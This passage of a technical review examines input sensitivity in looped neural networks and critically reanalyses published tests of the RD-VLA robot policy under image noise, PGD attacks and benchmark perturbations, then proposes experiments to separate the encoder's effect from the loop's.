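The first theorem proves only that a suitable update exists, and the update it constructs already contains $F$. It doesn't show that a small network could implement this update or that training would find it. Liu and colleagues dismiss the version with a constant $\varepsilon$, since learning it is no different from learning $F$ directly. The division loop is better evidence that iteration can replace complexity, because multiplication and subtraction are simpler than the function the loop computes.

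### Sensitivity in trained loops

Liu and colleagues then measured sensitivity in trained loops on four kinds of task. For the three numerical tasks, they compared pairs of nearby inputs and took the largest amplification ratio they found, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Task | Early sensitivity | Later sensitivity | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing blur from photographs (two loops) | 0.14 and 0.44 after 1 iteration | about 5 in both, over 100 iterations | image quality rose, then levelled off |
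| Computing a steady fluid flow from the forces on it | 23.1 after 1 | about 367 after 50 | 7.8% |
| Linear programming | low after 1 | much higher after 8 | 14.6% |
| Language-model reasoning | 29.2 after 2 | 52.5 after 16 | not measured |

The sensitivities can't be compared between rows because each task has its own units, but within each numerical task, sensitivity rose while the answers improved, as in the division loop. The looped models were also good at these tasks. On the fluid problem, the loop's average error was less than half that of a same-sized network without a loop, and well below that of a network with twelve times as many parameters. So the rising sensitivity was not a sign of a loop going out of control.

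The language experiment used Huginn, and its evidence is weaker. Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts that differed by one or two words but needed very different answers. For each pair, they measured edit distance, which counts changed characters, and divided the distance between the outputs by the distance between the prompts. In one pair, the model had to explain the difference between "charge and voltage" or between "charge and pay". After two iterations it only repeated each prompt, but by the eighth it gave a physics definition for one and a finance definition for the other.

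Repeating the prompts gives a ratio of 1, but the average across all pairs was already 29.2 after two iterations. Most pairs must therefore have behaved differently from this example, and some of the measured difference may have little to do with meaning. A control set of prompts with different wording but the same meaning would help separate the effect of meaning from the effect of wording.

### Sensitivity the task does not require

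Liu and colleagues answer the objection that a steep loop must be fragile by saying that the sensitivity is "inherent to the target". Any model that computes a function correctly, with or without a loop, has to follow the function's sharp changes. This is true of a model that is correct for every input it could receive, including noisy ones. But a trained model is only approximately correct, and even a very accurate approximation can have the wrong slope. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100{,}000x)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1,000.

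Their measurements concern changes that should alter the answer, so a loop that also responded strongly to irrelevant changes could have produced the same curves. For the photographs, they altered the sharp image and then blurred it. Their formula adds the same noise to the original and altered versions, so the noise cancels when the two are compared. For the fluid, they altered the flow and computed the force that would produce the altered flow. For linear programming, they solved each altered problem again.

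A loop with two inputs makes the difference explicit. Let $u$ describe something the answer depends on, such as the position of an object, and let $v$ be noise that the answer should ignore. Suppose the right answer is $10u$ and the loop is

$$z_{k+1} = 0.9\,z_k + u + c\,v.$$

The loop converges to $10u + 10cv$. Correct answers require the sensitivity of 10 to $u$ but not the sensitivity of $10c$ to $v$. If the test data contain no noise, $v$ is always zero and the loop scores perfectly whatever $c$ is, so high accuracy on clean data is not evidence that $c$ is small.

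Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew the same distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They found that networks were too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and also too insensitive to many changes that matter. A single measure of overall sensitivity can't distinguish these faults.

For a robot, random pixel noise belongs with $v$, because it does not move the object and so leaves the right action unchanged. Yet in the tests by Trinh and colleagues, it cut RD-VLA's success rate to 14.8 per cent. The noisy images must still have contained enough information to work out the right action, because the two policies without a latent loop completed about nine tasks in ten under the same noise. RD-VLA's failure therefore can't be attributed to sensitivity in the target itself.

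### When the two cannot be separated

In some tasks, noise can change the input in the same way as the information needed for the answer. Suppose blur reduces a pattern of fine stripes to a fifth of its strength. To restore the stripes, a loop has to amplify the pattern fivefold. If camera noise contains the same pattern, the loop will amplify that fivefold too, unless it can use the rest of the image to tell the noise from the stripes.

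*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proved a general form of this problem for methods that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements, as medical scanners do. If two images differ by a detail of size 1 but their measurements differ by only 0.001, any method that reconstructs both correctly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 1,000. This holds for any network architecture, so removing the loop would not help.

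They also showed that such failures can happen without an attacker. Many perturbations close to a damaging one do similar harm, so random noise has some chance of landing among them. In one test, they tried 100 random noise patterns on a network for magnetic resonance imaging and picked the worst result, in which the network drew a dark area that was not in the original image.

This supports Liu and colleagues' claim that steepness can be a property of the task. It also means that sensitivity can do harm even when the task requires it. A loop that recovers fine detail from poor measurements may unavoidably amplify some of the noise, and the only remedies are better measurements or less detailed answers.

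### Should a loop have a limit on its sensitivity?

Liu and colleagues advise against imposing one Lipschitz limit on all inputs. They accept that such a limit improves robustness, but argue that it removes the main advantage of a loop, the ability to produce a steep function from a simple update. They recommend building knowledge of the task into the update instead, as they did by including the known blur in their deblurring loops.

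Others impose such limits on purpose. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, trained networks that compute their output from the fixed point of one repeated layer, and constructed the weights so that a chosen limit always holds. They tested them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and searched for the largest sensitivity that an attack could find:

| Limit | Largest sensitivity found | Test error |
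|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 2.08% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.81% |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.36% |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 4.44% |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 7.41% |

The unlimited network was about 80 times as sensitive as the one with a limit of 5, and slightly less accurate. Nearly all of its worst-case sensitivity was therefore unnecessary for the task. The network with a limit of 1 never amplifies a change in the image, measured in Euclidean distance, and still classifies 97.6 per cent of the digits correctly.

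The rise in error under the tightest limits must come from how training behaves under those limits, not from the effect that Liu and colleagues warn about. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so multiplying every score by 0.04 turns a network with a limit of 5 into one with a limit of 0.2 without changing any classification. The tighter limit therefore rules out none of the more accurate network's decisions. The rescaling does not make the network more robust, because it shrinks the margins between scores by the same factor.

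Scaling down the output doesn't work when its size matters. A loop that has to return $1/x$ can't return a scaled-down version, and neither can a robot policy whose output is a movement of a certain length. The objection to uniform limits on amplification is therefore much stronger for these tasks than for classification. Even so, *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) reports that control policies with small Lipschitz bounds withstood random noise, disturbances and attacks significantly better, although designers had to give up some performance.

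How much a limit on sensitivity reduces a loop's usefulness also depends on how high the limit is. Movahedi and colleagues give a condition under which their looped transformer contracts at one rate for all inputs. If the block has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, and receives the previous state with weight $\alpha$ and the input with weight $\beta$, the condition is $\alpha\lambda < 1$. By the bound in the previous section, the sensitivity of the fixed point is then at most $\beta\lambda/(1 - \alpha\lambda)$. This limit is the same for all inputs, but it can be very high if $\alpha\lambda$ is close to one.

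A high enough limit on sensitivity allows everything a realistic task requires. A lemma in Liu and colleagues' proof states that every locally Lipschitz function has a single finite Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For $1/x$ with $x$ between 0.01 and 1, that constant is 10,000. But a limit of 10,000 offers little protection at $x = 1$, where the task needs a sensitivity of only 1. A uniform limit has to be loose enough for the steepest part of the task, so it permits much more sensitivity than necessary everywhere else.

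A tight limit on amplification has the opposite fault, because the model can miss changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers that were proven to keep the same answer when an image changed slightly. They found changes within the proven range that led human judges to put the image in a different class. The classifiers kept their old answers, which were now wrong.

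In the two-input loop, the total sensitivity, measured in Euclidean distance, is $10\sqrt{1 + c^2}$. Limiting it to 5 makes the right answer impossible, and limiting it to 10 permits the right answer only if $c$ is zero. A limit of 20 lets the response to noise reach 17.3, which is more than the response of 10 to the object's position.

Liu and colleagues propose that future work instead aim to guarantee contraction at every input while letting the rate vary. This would preserve steep answers and make the loop converge, but it would not remove unnecessary sensitivity. The two-input loop multiplies its previous state by 0.9 whatever the value of $c$, so a condition on the contraction rate does not limit its response to noise.

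## What happened when a robot policy that reasons in a loop was given noisy images?

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues tested RD-VLA on simulated tasks. It completed 89.2 per cent of them with clean camera images, 14.8 per cent with strong Gaussian noise on the images, and none under a PGD attack. Two policies without a latent loop did far better in both the noise and attack tests. These results leave little doubt that RD-VLA is fragile, but they are much weaker evidence that its loop is the reason. The three policies differ in many other ways, and the attack used to test extra iterations was too strong to show whether the error grows with each iteration.

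### How RD-VLA computes an action

RD-VLA, which Tur and colleagues presented in February 2026, has a conventional backbone that runs once for each observation and an action head that runs in a loop. In the backbone, the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP turn the pictures from two cameras, one on the robot's wrist, into 256 tokens each. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers processes these tokens along with the written instruction and 64 learned tokens, which collect information useful for acting.

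Like Huginn, the action head has a prelude, a core and a coda. In the prelude, eight learned vectors attend to features from the backbone's twelfth layer and become the loop's encoded input. The latent state also consists of eight vectors, which start as random numbers. At each iteration, the core merges the latent state with the encoded input, as Huginn's does. The resulting eight vectors then attend to one another, to the image features in the backbone's final layer and to a reading of the robot's position. After the last iteration, the coda attends to the final-layer features again, and a linear layer converts its output into a movement.

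Tur and colleagues initialized the state randomly so that the core would learn an update that works from any starting state. They supplied the encoded input at every iteration so that the state would still reflect the observation after many iterations.

Noise in an image can affect the robot's movement through the encoded input, the core's attention to image features, and the coda's attention to the same features. The coda's route bypasses the loop, so the coda would still receive noisy features even if the loop removed all noise from the latent state.

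The loop can run for a fixed number of iterations or stop by itself. The stopping rule compares the movements predicted at successive iterations and ends the loop once their squared difference falls below a threshold, such as 0.001. In one simulated episode, the policy stopped after 7 to 9 iterations during simple motions and after about 14 during harder ones such as grasping. With clean images, the repetition is clearly necessary, as Tur and colleagues found when they fixed the count:

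| Iterations | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% |
| 2 | 40.5% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 92.6% |
| 12 | 93.0% |
| 24 | 93.1% |
| 32 | 92.1% |

### Success under noise and attack

These figures come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a named item and placing it in a basket. Trinh and colleagues used its four suites of ten tasks, with three random seeds and five attempts per task. Each condition therefore has 12 suite-and-seed cells of 50 episodes, or 600 episodes in all. They ran RD-VLA with 12 iterations and compared it with OpenVLA-OFT, which has about 7 billion parameters and no reasoning step, and DeepThinkVLA, which has about 3 billion and writes a plan before it acts. The policies completed these percentages of their tasks:

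| Condition | RD-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.2 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 91.5 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.05 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.2 | 14.8 | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 75.5 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 49.8 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.2 is a typical error of a fifth of the brightness range. RD-VLA's success rate fell with every increase in noise, while OpenVLA-OFT's never fell by more than 7.5 points and DeepThinkVLA's hardly changed. At the highest noise level, RD-VLA failed every attempt in the suite that varies the objects and completed about a fifth of the tasks in each of the other suites. RD-VLA had done best on the object suite in the tests by Tur and colleagues, with 99 per cent success.

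The direction of a perturbation matters a great deal for RD-VLA. Trinh and colleagues also tested RD-VLA on perturbations they had computed for DeepThinkVLA with a single gradient step. With a budget of 4/255, RD-VLA still completed 87.7 per cent of its tasks. It completed none under a ten-step PGD attack with the same budget that targeted RD-VLA itself.

Noise was also added directly to the robot's movements, to check whether RD-VLA's movements simply leave less room for error. With noise of 0.1, RD-VLA completed 76.2 per cent of its tasks, down 13 points from undisturbed runs. OpenVLA-OFT completed 80.5 per cent, down 16 points, and DeepThinkVLA 86.7 per cent, down 6. With noise of 0.5, all three fell below 9 per cent. RD-VLA is therefore no more sensitive to movement noise than OpenVLA-OFT, and its trouble with noisy images must arise mostly before the movement leaves the policy.

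Under image noise of 0.2, RD-VLA's actions changed the most, by an average of 0.922, compared with 0.368 for DeepThinkVLA and 0.112 for OpenVLA-OFT. Dividing these changes by 0.2 gives the amplification ratios that Trinh and colleagues report: 4.61, 1.84 and 0.56.

### Failures that do not involve noise

The authors repeated the comparison on the benchmark from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which alters one feature of a LIBERO task at a time. For each kind of change they ran 240 episodes per policy, on 16 tasks:

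| What changed | RD-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.5% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Sensor noise | 15.0% | 78.8% | 88.8% |
| Background textures | 12.1% | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 57.5% | 76.2% |
| Lighting | 41.7% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.4% | 85.0% | 72.5% |
| Layout of the objects | 20.0% | 46.2% | 60.0% |
| Robot's starting position | 25.4% | 37.5% | 47.5% |

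Trinh and colleagues report that RD-VLA lost at least 30 points more than OpenVLA-OFT on six of the seven changes. Object layout is one of the six only if we use their second sample of 64 tasks, where the difference was 38.4 points. The difference was 23.8 points in the 16 tasks they had registered in advance, and they added the larger sample because those 16 included too many difficult tasks.

The exception is a change in the robot's starting position, where RD-VLA lost only 9.6 points more than OpenVLA-OFT. Trinh and colleagues take this as a limit on their explanation, since the loop doesn't seem to add much fragility there. But the difference is small because both models did badly. OpenVLA-OFT lost 57.5 points and RD-VLA lost 67, about as many as RD-VLA lost under several other changes.

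RD-VLA lost 67 points when only the wording of the instructions changed and the images stayed clean, which is harder to explain by image noise. A loop that amplifies any change in its input could cause this drop, but so could a small model that learned its training tasks too narrowly and fails on anything unfamiliar.

### Does DeepThinkVLA's written plan protect it?

DeepThinkVLA withstood noise best. To test whether writing a plan filters out the noise, Trinh and colleagues forced the plan to be empty and left the rest of the model unchanged. Success fell from 93.0 to 92.7 per cent with clean images and from 92.7 to 91.2 per cent under noise of 0.2. The 1.5-point drop under noise could easily be due to chance. Pairing individual episodes gives an estimate of 1.43 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.59 to 3.45, so any benefit from the plan at this noise level is probably small.

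The robot's movements also depend only weakly on what the plan contains. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the object named in the plan with a different one, the policy still completed 87.0 per cent of its tasks, and when they shuffled the text, it completed 95.5 per cent.

This ablation tested only Gaussian noise. Under PGD at 8/255, DeepThinkVLA's completion rate was 31.6 points higher than OpenVLA-OFT's, but how much the plan contributed is unknown. Emptying the plan also doesn't remove whatever the model gained from learning to write plans. *TacitVLA* (2026) suggests that this gain can be considerable. It compares three versions of one policy on the LIBERO-Plus tasks. The version without reasoning completed 67.6 per cent, the version that writes its reasoning completed 73.5, and a version that learned from written reasoning but writes nothing while acting completed 72.9. Nearly all of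 the improvement therefore came from training. If the same is true of DeepThinkVLA, removing the plan at run time would change little even if learning to write plans had made the policy more robust.

### The iteration sweep

To find out how RD-VLA's loop contributes to its fragility, Trinh and colleagues tested whether each iteration multiplies the error by a constant factor. They estimated the factor from the Gaussian results. RD-VLA's ratio of 4.61 is 8.22 times OpenVLA-OFT's 0.56. If the loop causes the whole difference over 12 iterations, each iteration multiplies the error by the twelfth root of 8.22, which is 1.192. Four more iterations should then roughly double the error, because $1.192^4 \approx 2.02$.

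They ran RD-VLA with 4, 8 and 12 iterations, without retraining it, and attacked it with PGD at 8/255 each time:

| Iterations | Success, clean images | Success under PGD | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.8% | 0% | 48.68 ± 0.62 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 0% | 48.70 ± 0.41 |
| 12 | 89.2% | 0% | 48.96 ± 0.30 |

The ratio rose by half a per cent between 8 and 12 iterations, rather than doubling as predicted. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the amplification is "structural, not cumulative". They attribute it to the encoder and the fixed point that the loop reaches, with no contribution from the number of iterations. This implies that reducing the amplification requires making the encoder or the fixed point less sensitive, since shortening the loop would not help.

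Trinh and colleagues give less weight to the result at four iterations because, they say, RD-VLA's training used 12. But Tur and colleagues report that they drew the number of iterations at random from a distribution centred near 32, and computed gradients through only the last eight. If the distribution had a spread of 0.5, as its formula suggests, only about 6 per cent of the draws were 12 or lower, and about 1.5 per cent were 8 or lower. In an appendix, Trinh and colleagues call 12 the mean of a random count, so they may have tested weights from a different training run or mistaken the usual run-time setting for the training setting.

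The discrepancy matters little when comparing 8 and 12 iterations, because the policy works well at both. But if Tur and colleagues' description applies, all three settings use few iterations compared with training, and the four-iteration setting differs from the others only in degree. The sweep could also have gone up to 32 iterations, where RD-VLA still completes 92.1 per cent of its tasks on clean images.

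### A saturated output cannot reveal growth

The ratio is flat across iterations but varies greatly with perturbation size. With 12 iterations, Trinh and colleagues measured an average action change of 1.510 under PGD at 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255, an increase of less than 2 per cent. The ratio falls from about 96 to about 49 only because the denominator doubles.

An output is *saturated* when it no longer responds to a larger perturbation, and it then can't respond to extra growth inside the loop either. Suppose the error doubled between 8 and 12 iterations. A perturbation of 8/255 should then have about the same effect after 8 iterations as one of 4/255 has after 12. The measured change for 4/255 after 12 iterations is 1.510. Dividing that by 8/255 gives the ratio expected under doubling at 8 iterations, allowing for saturation, which is about 48.1. The measured ratio in the sweep was 48.70,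 with a standard error of 0.41. The data are therefore about as compatible with doubling as with no growth.

Trinh and colleagues calculate that the observed ratio lies about 80 standard errors below the prediction. That calculation assumes the output could have doubled. A doubled ratio would have required an average action change of about 3.1, but the largest single-step change in an attacked episode averaged only about 2.6.

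Part of the saturation probably comes from measuring the change by comparing actions step by step between one episode with clean images and one under attack. Once the robot's position differs between the two episodes, its cameras show different scenes, and its actions would differ even without further attack. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) describes this as the general pattern in robot policies, with early action errors accumulating into large deviations in the robot's path.

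In RD-VLA's case, the distance between the robot's hand positions in the two runs, added up over an episode, came to about 74 metres. Episodes lasted at most 300 steps, so if that total is a sum over steps, the hands were on average at least about 25 centimetres apart. The actions compared were mostly responses to different situations. The average difference between such actions depends on how widely the robot's actions vary in general, and there is little reason for it to change with the number of iterations.

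Trinh and colleagues noticed the saturation and explain it differently. A perturbation above a certain size may push the latent state out of its usual basin of attraction and into another, where it settles at a point that no longer depends on the perturbation's size, as in the tanh loop described earlier. But a robot that has wandered off would also produce a constant action change, so these measurements cannot distinguish the two explanations.

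The figure of 1.192 is also a poor basis for the test. It comes from Gaussian noise, while the sweep used PGD, which gives a ratio more than ten times as large. Deriving it means attributing the entire difference between RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT to the loop, although the policies also differ in size, head and training. The two ratios used to derive it are each uncertain by about a third. Even clearly rejecting 1.192 would not rule out slower growth per iteration, or growth that occurs only at small perturbations.

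### What a loop that settles would have shown

A flat curve measured without saturation would have ruled out steady compounding, but it would not have been a surprising property of RD-VLA's architecture. Any contracting loop that re-reads its input produces a flat curve once it has settled, as the series for the input sensitivity showed.

We can use the stopping rule to estimate how quickly RD-VLA settles. Tur and colleagues found that the loop stopped after 3.4 iterations on average with a threshold of 0.01, and after 10.6 with a threshold of 0.0001. The threshold applies to the squared change in the predicted action, so the change itself shrank tenfold over about 7.2 iterations, which means each iteration multiplied it by about 0.73.

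In the one-number loop with $a = 0.73$, the sensitivity reaches 72 per cent of its limit after 4 iterations, 92 per cent after 8 and 98 per cent after 12. It rises by 6 per cent from 8 to 12 iterations, and by 36 per cent from 4 to 12. The ratios in the sweep rose by 0.5 and 0.6 per cent over the same ranges, so the measured curve is flatter than this simple model of a settling loop predicts, most clearly at low iteration counts.

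This extra flatness could come from saturation, from noise that reaches the action through the coda without passing through the loop, or from an error that settles faster than the action as a whole. The estimate of 0.73 is rough, since it averages over many scenes and treats eight vectors as a single number. It still shows that convergence alone doesn't explain a curve that is flat from four iterations onward.

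### The ratio in matching units

Trinh and colleagues divide the length of a whole action by the typical error in one pixel value. Dividing by the noise's total length instead changes RD-VLA's ratio from 4.61 to about 0.012, assuming images of 224 by 224 pixels. That size is consistent with RD-VLA's encoders, which produce 256 tokens per image in a 16 by 16 grid, because the usual patch size is 14 pixels.

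Another way to measure input and output alike is to compare the typical change in one of the action's seven components with the typical error in one pixel value, which means dividing the action change by $\sqrt{7}$ before dividing by 0.2. The three conventions give:

| Policy | As published | Typical size on both sides | Total length on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-VLA | 4.61 | 1.74 | 0.012 |
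| DeepThinkVLA | 1.84 | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.001 |

Measured by typical size, RD-VLA still amplifies the noise, but DeepThinkVLA now damps it instead of amplifying it. Measured by total length, all three policies damp it heavily. If the noise covered both cameras, RD-VLA's figure in the last column would fall further, to about 0.008. Under PGD at 8/255, the perturbation's total length is at most 12.2 for one image, so RD-VLA's ratio is at least 0.13. That minimum is about ten times its ratio under Gaussian noise but still well below one.

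The eightfold difference between RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT holds under every convention, provided that both policies express their actions on the same scale. But the figures are not enough to conclude that the loop itself amplifies errors. That would require comparing the size of the error in the latent state before and after an iteration.

### Is the loop the cause?

Trinh and colleagues tested only one policy for each kind of reasoning, so any other difference between the three policies could also explain the pattern. They acknowledge this and call their findings observations about particular models, but they still attribute the pattern to the loop, based on several controls.

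Comparing RD-VLA with OpenVLA-OFT partly controls for the backbone, since both use the Prismatic design. Under noise of 0.2, RD-VLA's success rate fell 9.9 times as much as OpenVLA-OFT's. But one backbone is roughly 14 times the size of the other, and the two were trained differently. Trinh and colleagues also attribute OpenVLA-OFT's low ratio to its two image encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, which they believe weaken Gaussian noise. RD-VLA uses the same two encoders, so if they do weaken the noise in OpenVLA-OFT, attributing RD-VLA's amplification to them requires a further argument.

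Trinh and colleagues infer that size does not determine robustness, because DeepThinkVLA, with 3 billion parameters, did better than OpenVLA-OFT, with 7 billion. The inference is reasonable, although the difference between these two policies is not statistically reliable under Gaussian noise. However, RD-VLA is both the smallest policy and the most fragile, and the comparison does not exclude the possibility that its 0.5 billion parameters are too few. Robustness could improve sharply between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and then depend on other things.

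They also found that RD-VLA's final linear layer shrinks every change to at most 0.091 of its length, and concluded that the amplification must occur earlier, in the recurrent layers. But the linear layer receives a normalised vector of 896 numbers, whose length is about 30 unless learned weights rescale it. The layer can therefore produce actions with a length of up to 2.7, which is large enough to allow a change of 0.922. The coda also lies between the loop and the linear layer, and it reads the image features directly. The norm of a single part can also overstate a policy's amplification. The same kind of calculation gives a bound of 856 for OpenVLA-OFT's action head, but that policy's measured ratio is 0.56.

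### Evidence from other policies

A much better control is a policy with RD-VLA's backbone and no loop, such as the one *VLA-Adapter* (2025) describes. That policy has the same two image encoders as RD-VLA, a 0.5-billion-parameter language model from the same family, and two cameras. *Hierarchical Reasoning Action Head for Tiny Vision-Language-Action Models* (Makineni, Sahoo and Tian, 2026) reports that it has the same backbone as RD-VLA and a purely feed-forward action head with 97 million parameters, compared with 72.3 million in RD-VLA's.

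Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVLA*, list VLA-Adapter's scores on LIBERO-Plus. They also tested a looped policy of their own against an unlooped one, Qwen3OFT, built from the same pretrained model. Their policy applies three layers of the language model up to eight times and reads the image only before the loop begins, so it is a carry loop. The table sets their figures beside those of Trinh and colleagues for RD-VLA:

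| What changed | RD-VLA (loop) | VLA-Adapter (no loop) | LoopVLA (loop) | Qwen3OFT (no loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 15.0% | 37.4% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Background textures | 12.1% | 70.2% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 13.8% | 76.6% | 58.3% | 45.6% |
| Lighting | 41.7% | 71.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.4% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| Layout of the objects | 20.0% | 57.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
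| Robot's starting position | 25.4% | 36.4% | 41.7% | 55.0% |

VLA-Adapter, which has no loop, also fails most of its tasks under sensor noise. It scores about 40 points below OpenVLA-OFT in that test, so a large part of RD-VLA's weakness to noise may well come from the small backbone it shares with VLA-Adapter. The backbone explains RD-VLA's other failures less easily. With new background textures, VLA-Adapter completes 70.2 per cent of its tasks and RD-VLA completes 12.1 per cent, and the gaps for camera viewpoint and instruction wording are also wide. Something in RD-VLA's head or training must account for these gaps.

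This comparison is limited because Trinh and colleagues ran only 16 tasks for each kind of change, a small sample of the benchmark, and the two policies were trained with different procedures. Published scores for VLA-Adapter are also inconsistent. Shen and colleagues report 60.4 per cent overall, while Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, report 44.7 per cent on the spatial suite and 40.8 per cent on the object suite.

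The comparison between LoopVLA and Qwen3OFT is closer to a controlled experiment. LoopVLA, the looped policy, scored 8 points lower than Qwen3OFT under noise and 13 points lower from new starting positions, but it scored higher when the camera or lighting changed. LoopVLA has 1.2 billion parameters and Qwen3OFT has 2.2 billion, so the difference in size may explain the 8-point gap under noise. A looped policy can therefore be reasonably robust to noise, at least when it uses a carry loop that repeats layers of the backbone.

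Policies without a loop can also collapse under noise. The benchmark results in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) include several that did about as badly as RD-VLA on sensor noise: OpenVLA completed 15.2 per cent of its tasks, NORA 12.8, WorldVLA 10.9 and UniVLA 21.2. UniVLA did this badly despite having 7.2 billion parameters and completing 95.2 per cent of the standard LIBERO tasks. Even two versions of the same policy, OpenVLA-OFT, differed by 26 points in *LIBERO-Plus*, scoring 75.8 and 49.9 per cent. If Trinh and colleagues had chosen UniVLA to represent policies without reasoning, that category would have looked nearly as fragile under noise as RD-VLA.

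Another kind of latent reasoning has been associated with greater robustness. The policy in *Latent Reasoning VLA* reasons through a short series of latent vectors instead of repeatedly refining one state. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50, or about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale if pixel values run to 255, it completed 76.0 per cent of the LIBERO tasks, compared with 55.7 per cent for a baseline without latent reasoning.

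No one seems to have published a direct replication of the noise, PGD or iteration tests on RD-VLA between July and early December 2026. The results for other policies make it implausible that loops in general cause such a collapse, but they don't show whether RD-VLA's loop makes its collapse worse than the backbone alone would.

### How to separate the encoder from the loop

Most of the necessary measurements can be made on a single camera frame, without running the robot. One would give RD-VLA a clean and a noisy version of the same frame, with the same random starting state, and compare the latent states after every iteration and the final actions. This removes the drift between episodes. Two runs on the clean frame with different starting states would show how much the action varies without added noise. This matters most at low iteration counts, when the latent state still depends on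 the starting state.

The noise should be small. At a noise level of 0.01, RD-VLA still completes 87.5 per cent of its tasks, so its output is unlikely to be saturated. A simple check is to double the noise and see whether the action change doubles too. If it doesn't, the ratio of action change to noise depends on the noise level as well as the policy, and can't be used to compare iteration counts.

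The sweep should then include one and two iterations, where the predictions of the competing explanations differ most. If each iteration multiplied the error by 1.192, the ratio would grow almost sevenfold between 1 and 12 iterations. If the loop settled at the rate estimated above, the ratio would reach about 27 per cent of its limit after one iteration and 47 per cent after two. If the ratio reached its full size after one iteration, the cause would be in the backbone, the coda or a single pass through the core, rather than in repetition. RD-VLA completes only 8.4 per cent of its tasks with one iteration, so success rates would be useless for this test, but the size of the change in its latent state and action would still be informative.

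Two experiments could help distinguish the remaining explanations. The first is to measure how far image noise moves the backbone's features, which would show whether the error is already large before it reaches the action head. The second is to give noisy features to the prelude, the core or the coda alone, and clean features to the other two. If noise in the coda's input accounts for most of the change in action, then the loop is largely irrelevant and fixed points aren't needed to explain the flat curve.

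The most decisive experiment would train several heads on one backbone with the same data and expose them to the same noise. Makineni and colleagues have done much of the groundwork. Besides comparing their own looped head with those of VLA-Adapter and RD-VLA, they trained a head with a single latent state and the same number of parameters as theirs. These comparisons concern clean performance and speed. Repeated under image noise, they would yield one of two results:

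| Head on the same backbone | If the backbone is fragile | If the loop adds fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | fails under noise | withstands noise better |
| Looped, few iterations | fails about equally | depends on how fast the error builds up |
| Looped, many iterations | fails about equally | fails most, or levels off at a high ratio |

A fair comparison would need heads that succeed equally often on clean images, because a looped head that stops after one or two iterations fails even without noise.

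## Which designs make the loop settle?

A looped model can lose correct answers when it runs for more iterations than it did in training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, peaked at 78.7 per cent but fell to 58.2 per cent after eight iterations, twice the number used in training.

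Several designs are meant to prevent such a collapse by making the loop settle, so that extra iterations barely change its state. Some work well on small puzzles. But most limit the state Jacobian, $J_z$, and leave the input Jacobian, $J_x$, unconstrained, so they make extra iterations safer without necessarily making the model less sensitive to input errors.

### Keeping the input in the loop

Researchers first saw this failure in deep-thinking networks, small convolutional networks that train on easy puzzles and then run for more iterations on harder ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied them in 2021. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues named the loss of accuracy under extra iterations *overthinking*. Labovich credits them with finding that a network must receive the puzzle again at every iteration to avoid overthinking. In 2024, Bear and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant of such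 networks to make them converge.

A network that re-reads its puzzle can stay accurate for thousands of iterations, but whether it settles can depend on the input as well as the design. In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) ran Bansal and colleagues' network for 5,000 iterations on mazes of up to 99 by 99 cells, although it had trained only on mazes of 9 by 9. When the starting cell had one opening, as in training, the network solved every maze. When it had three, the network gave a steady correct answer for only 25.3 per cent of the mazes. For another 16.8 per cent, its answer was still changing between iterations 4,900 and 5,000.

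A loop with too little access to its input can also settle without computing anything. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained looped models that receive the puzzle once per iteration and again before each update. When they removed the input before each update, the model learned an update that returned its state unchanged. Every state was then a fixed point, and the model solved none of the harder puzzles.

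Injection keeps the fixed point dependent on the input, including any error in it.

### Normalising the state

A transformer layer has a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input, and normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard spread. The *pre-norm* arrangement normalises only the copy of the input used in the layer's computation, so the residual sum can grow at every iteration. *Outer normalisation* rescales the sum itself, which keeps the state bounded.

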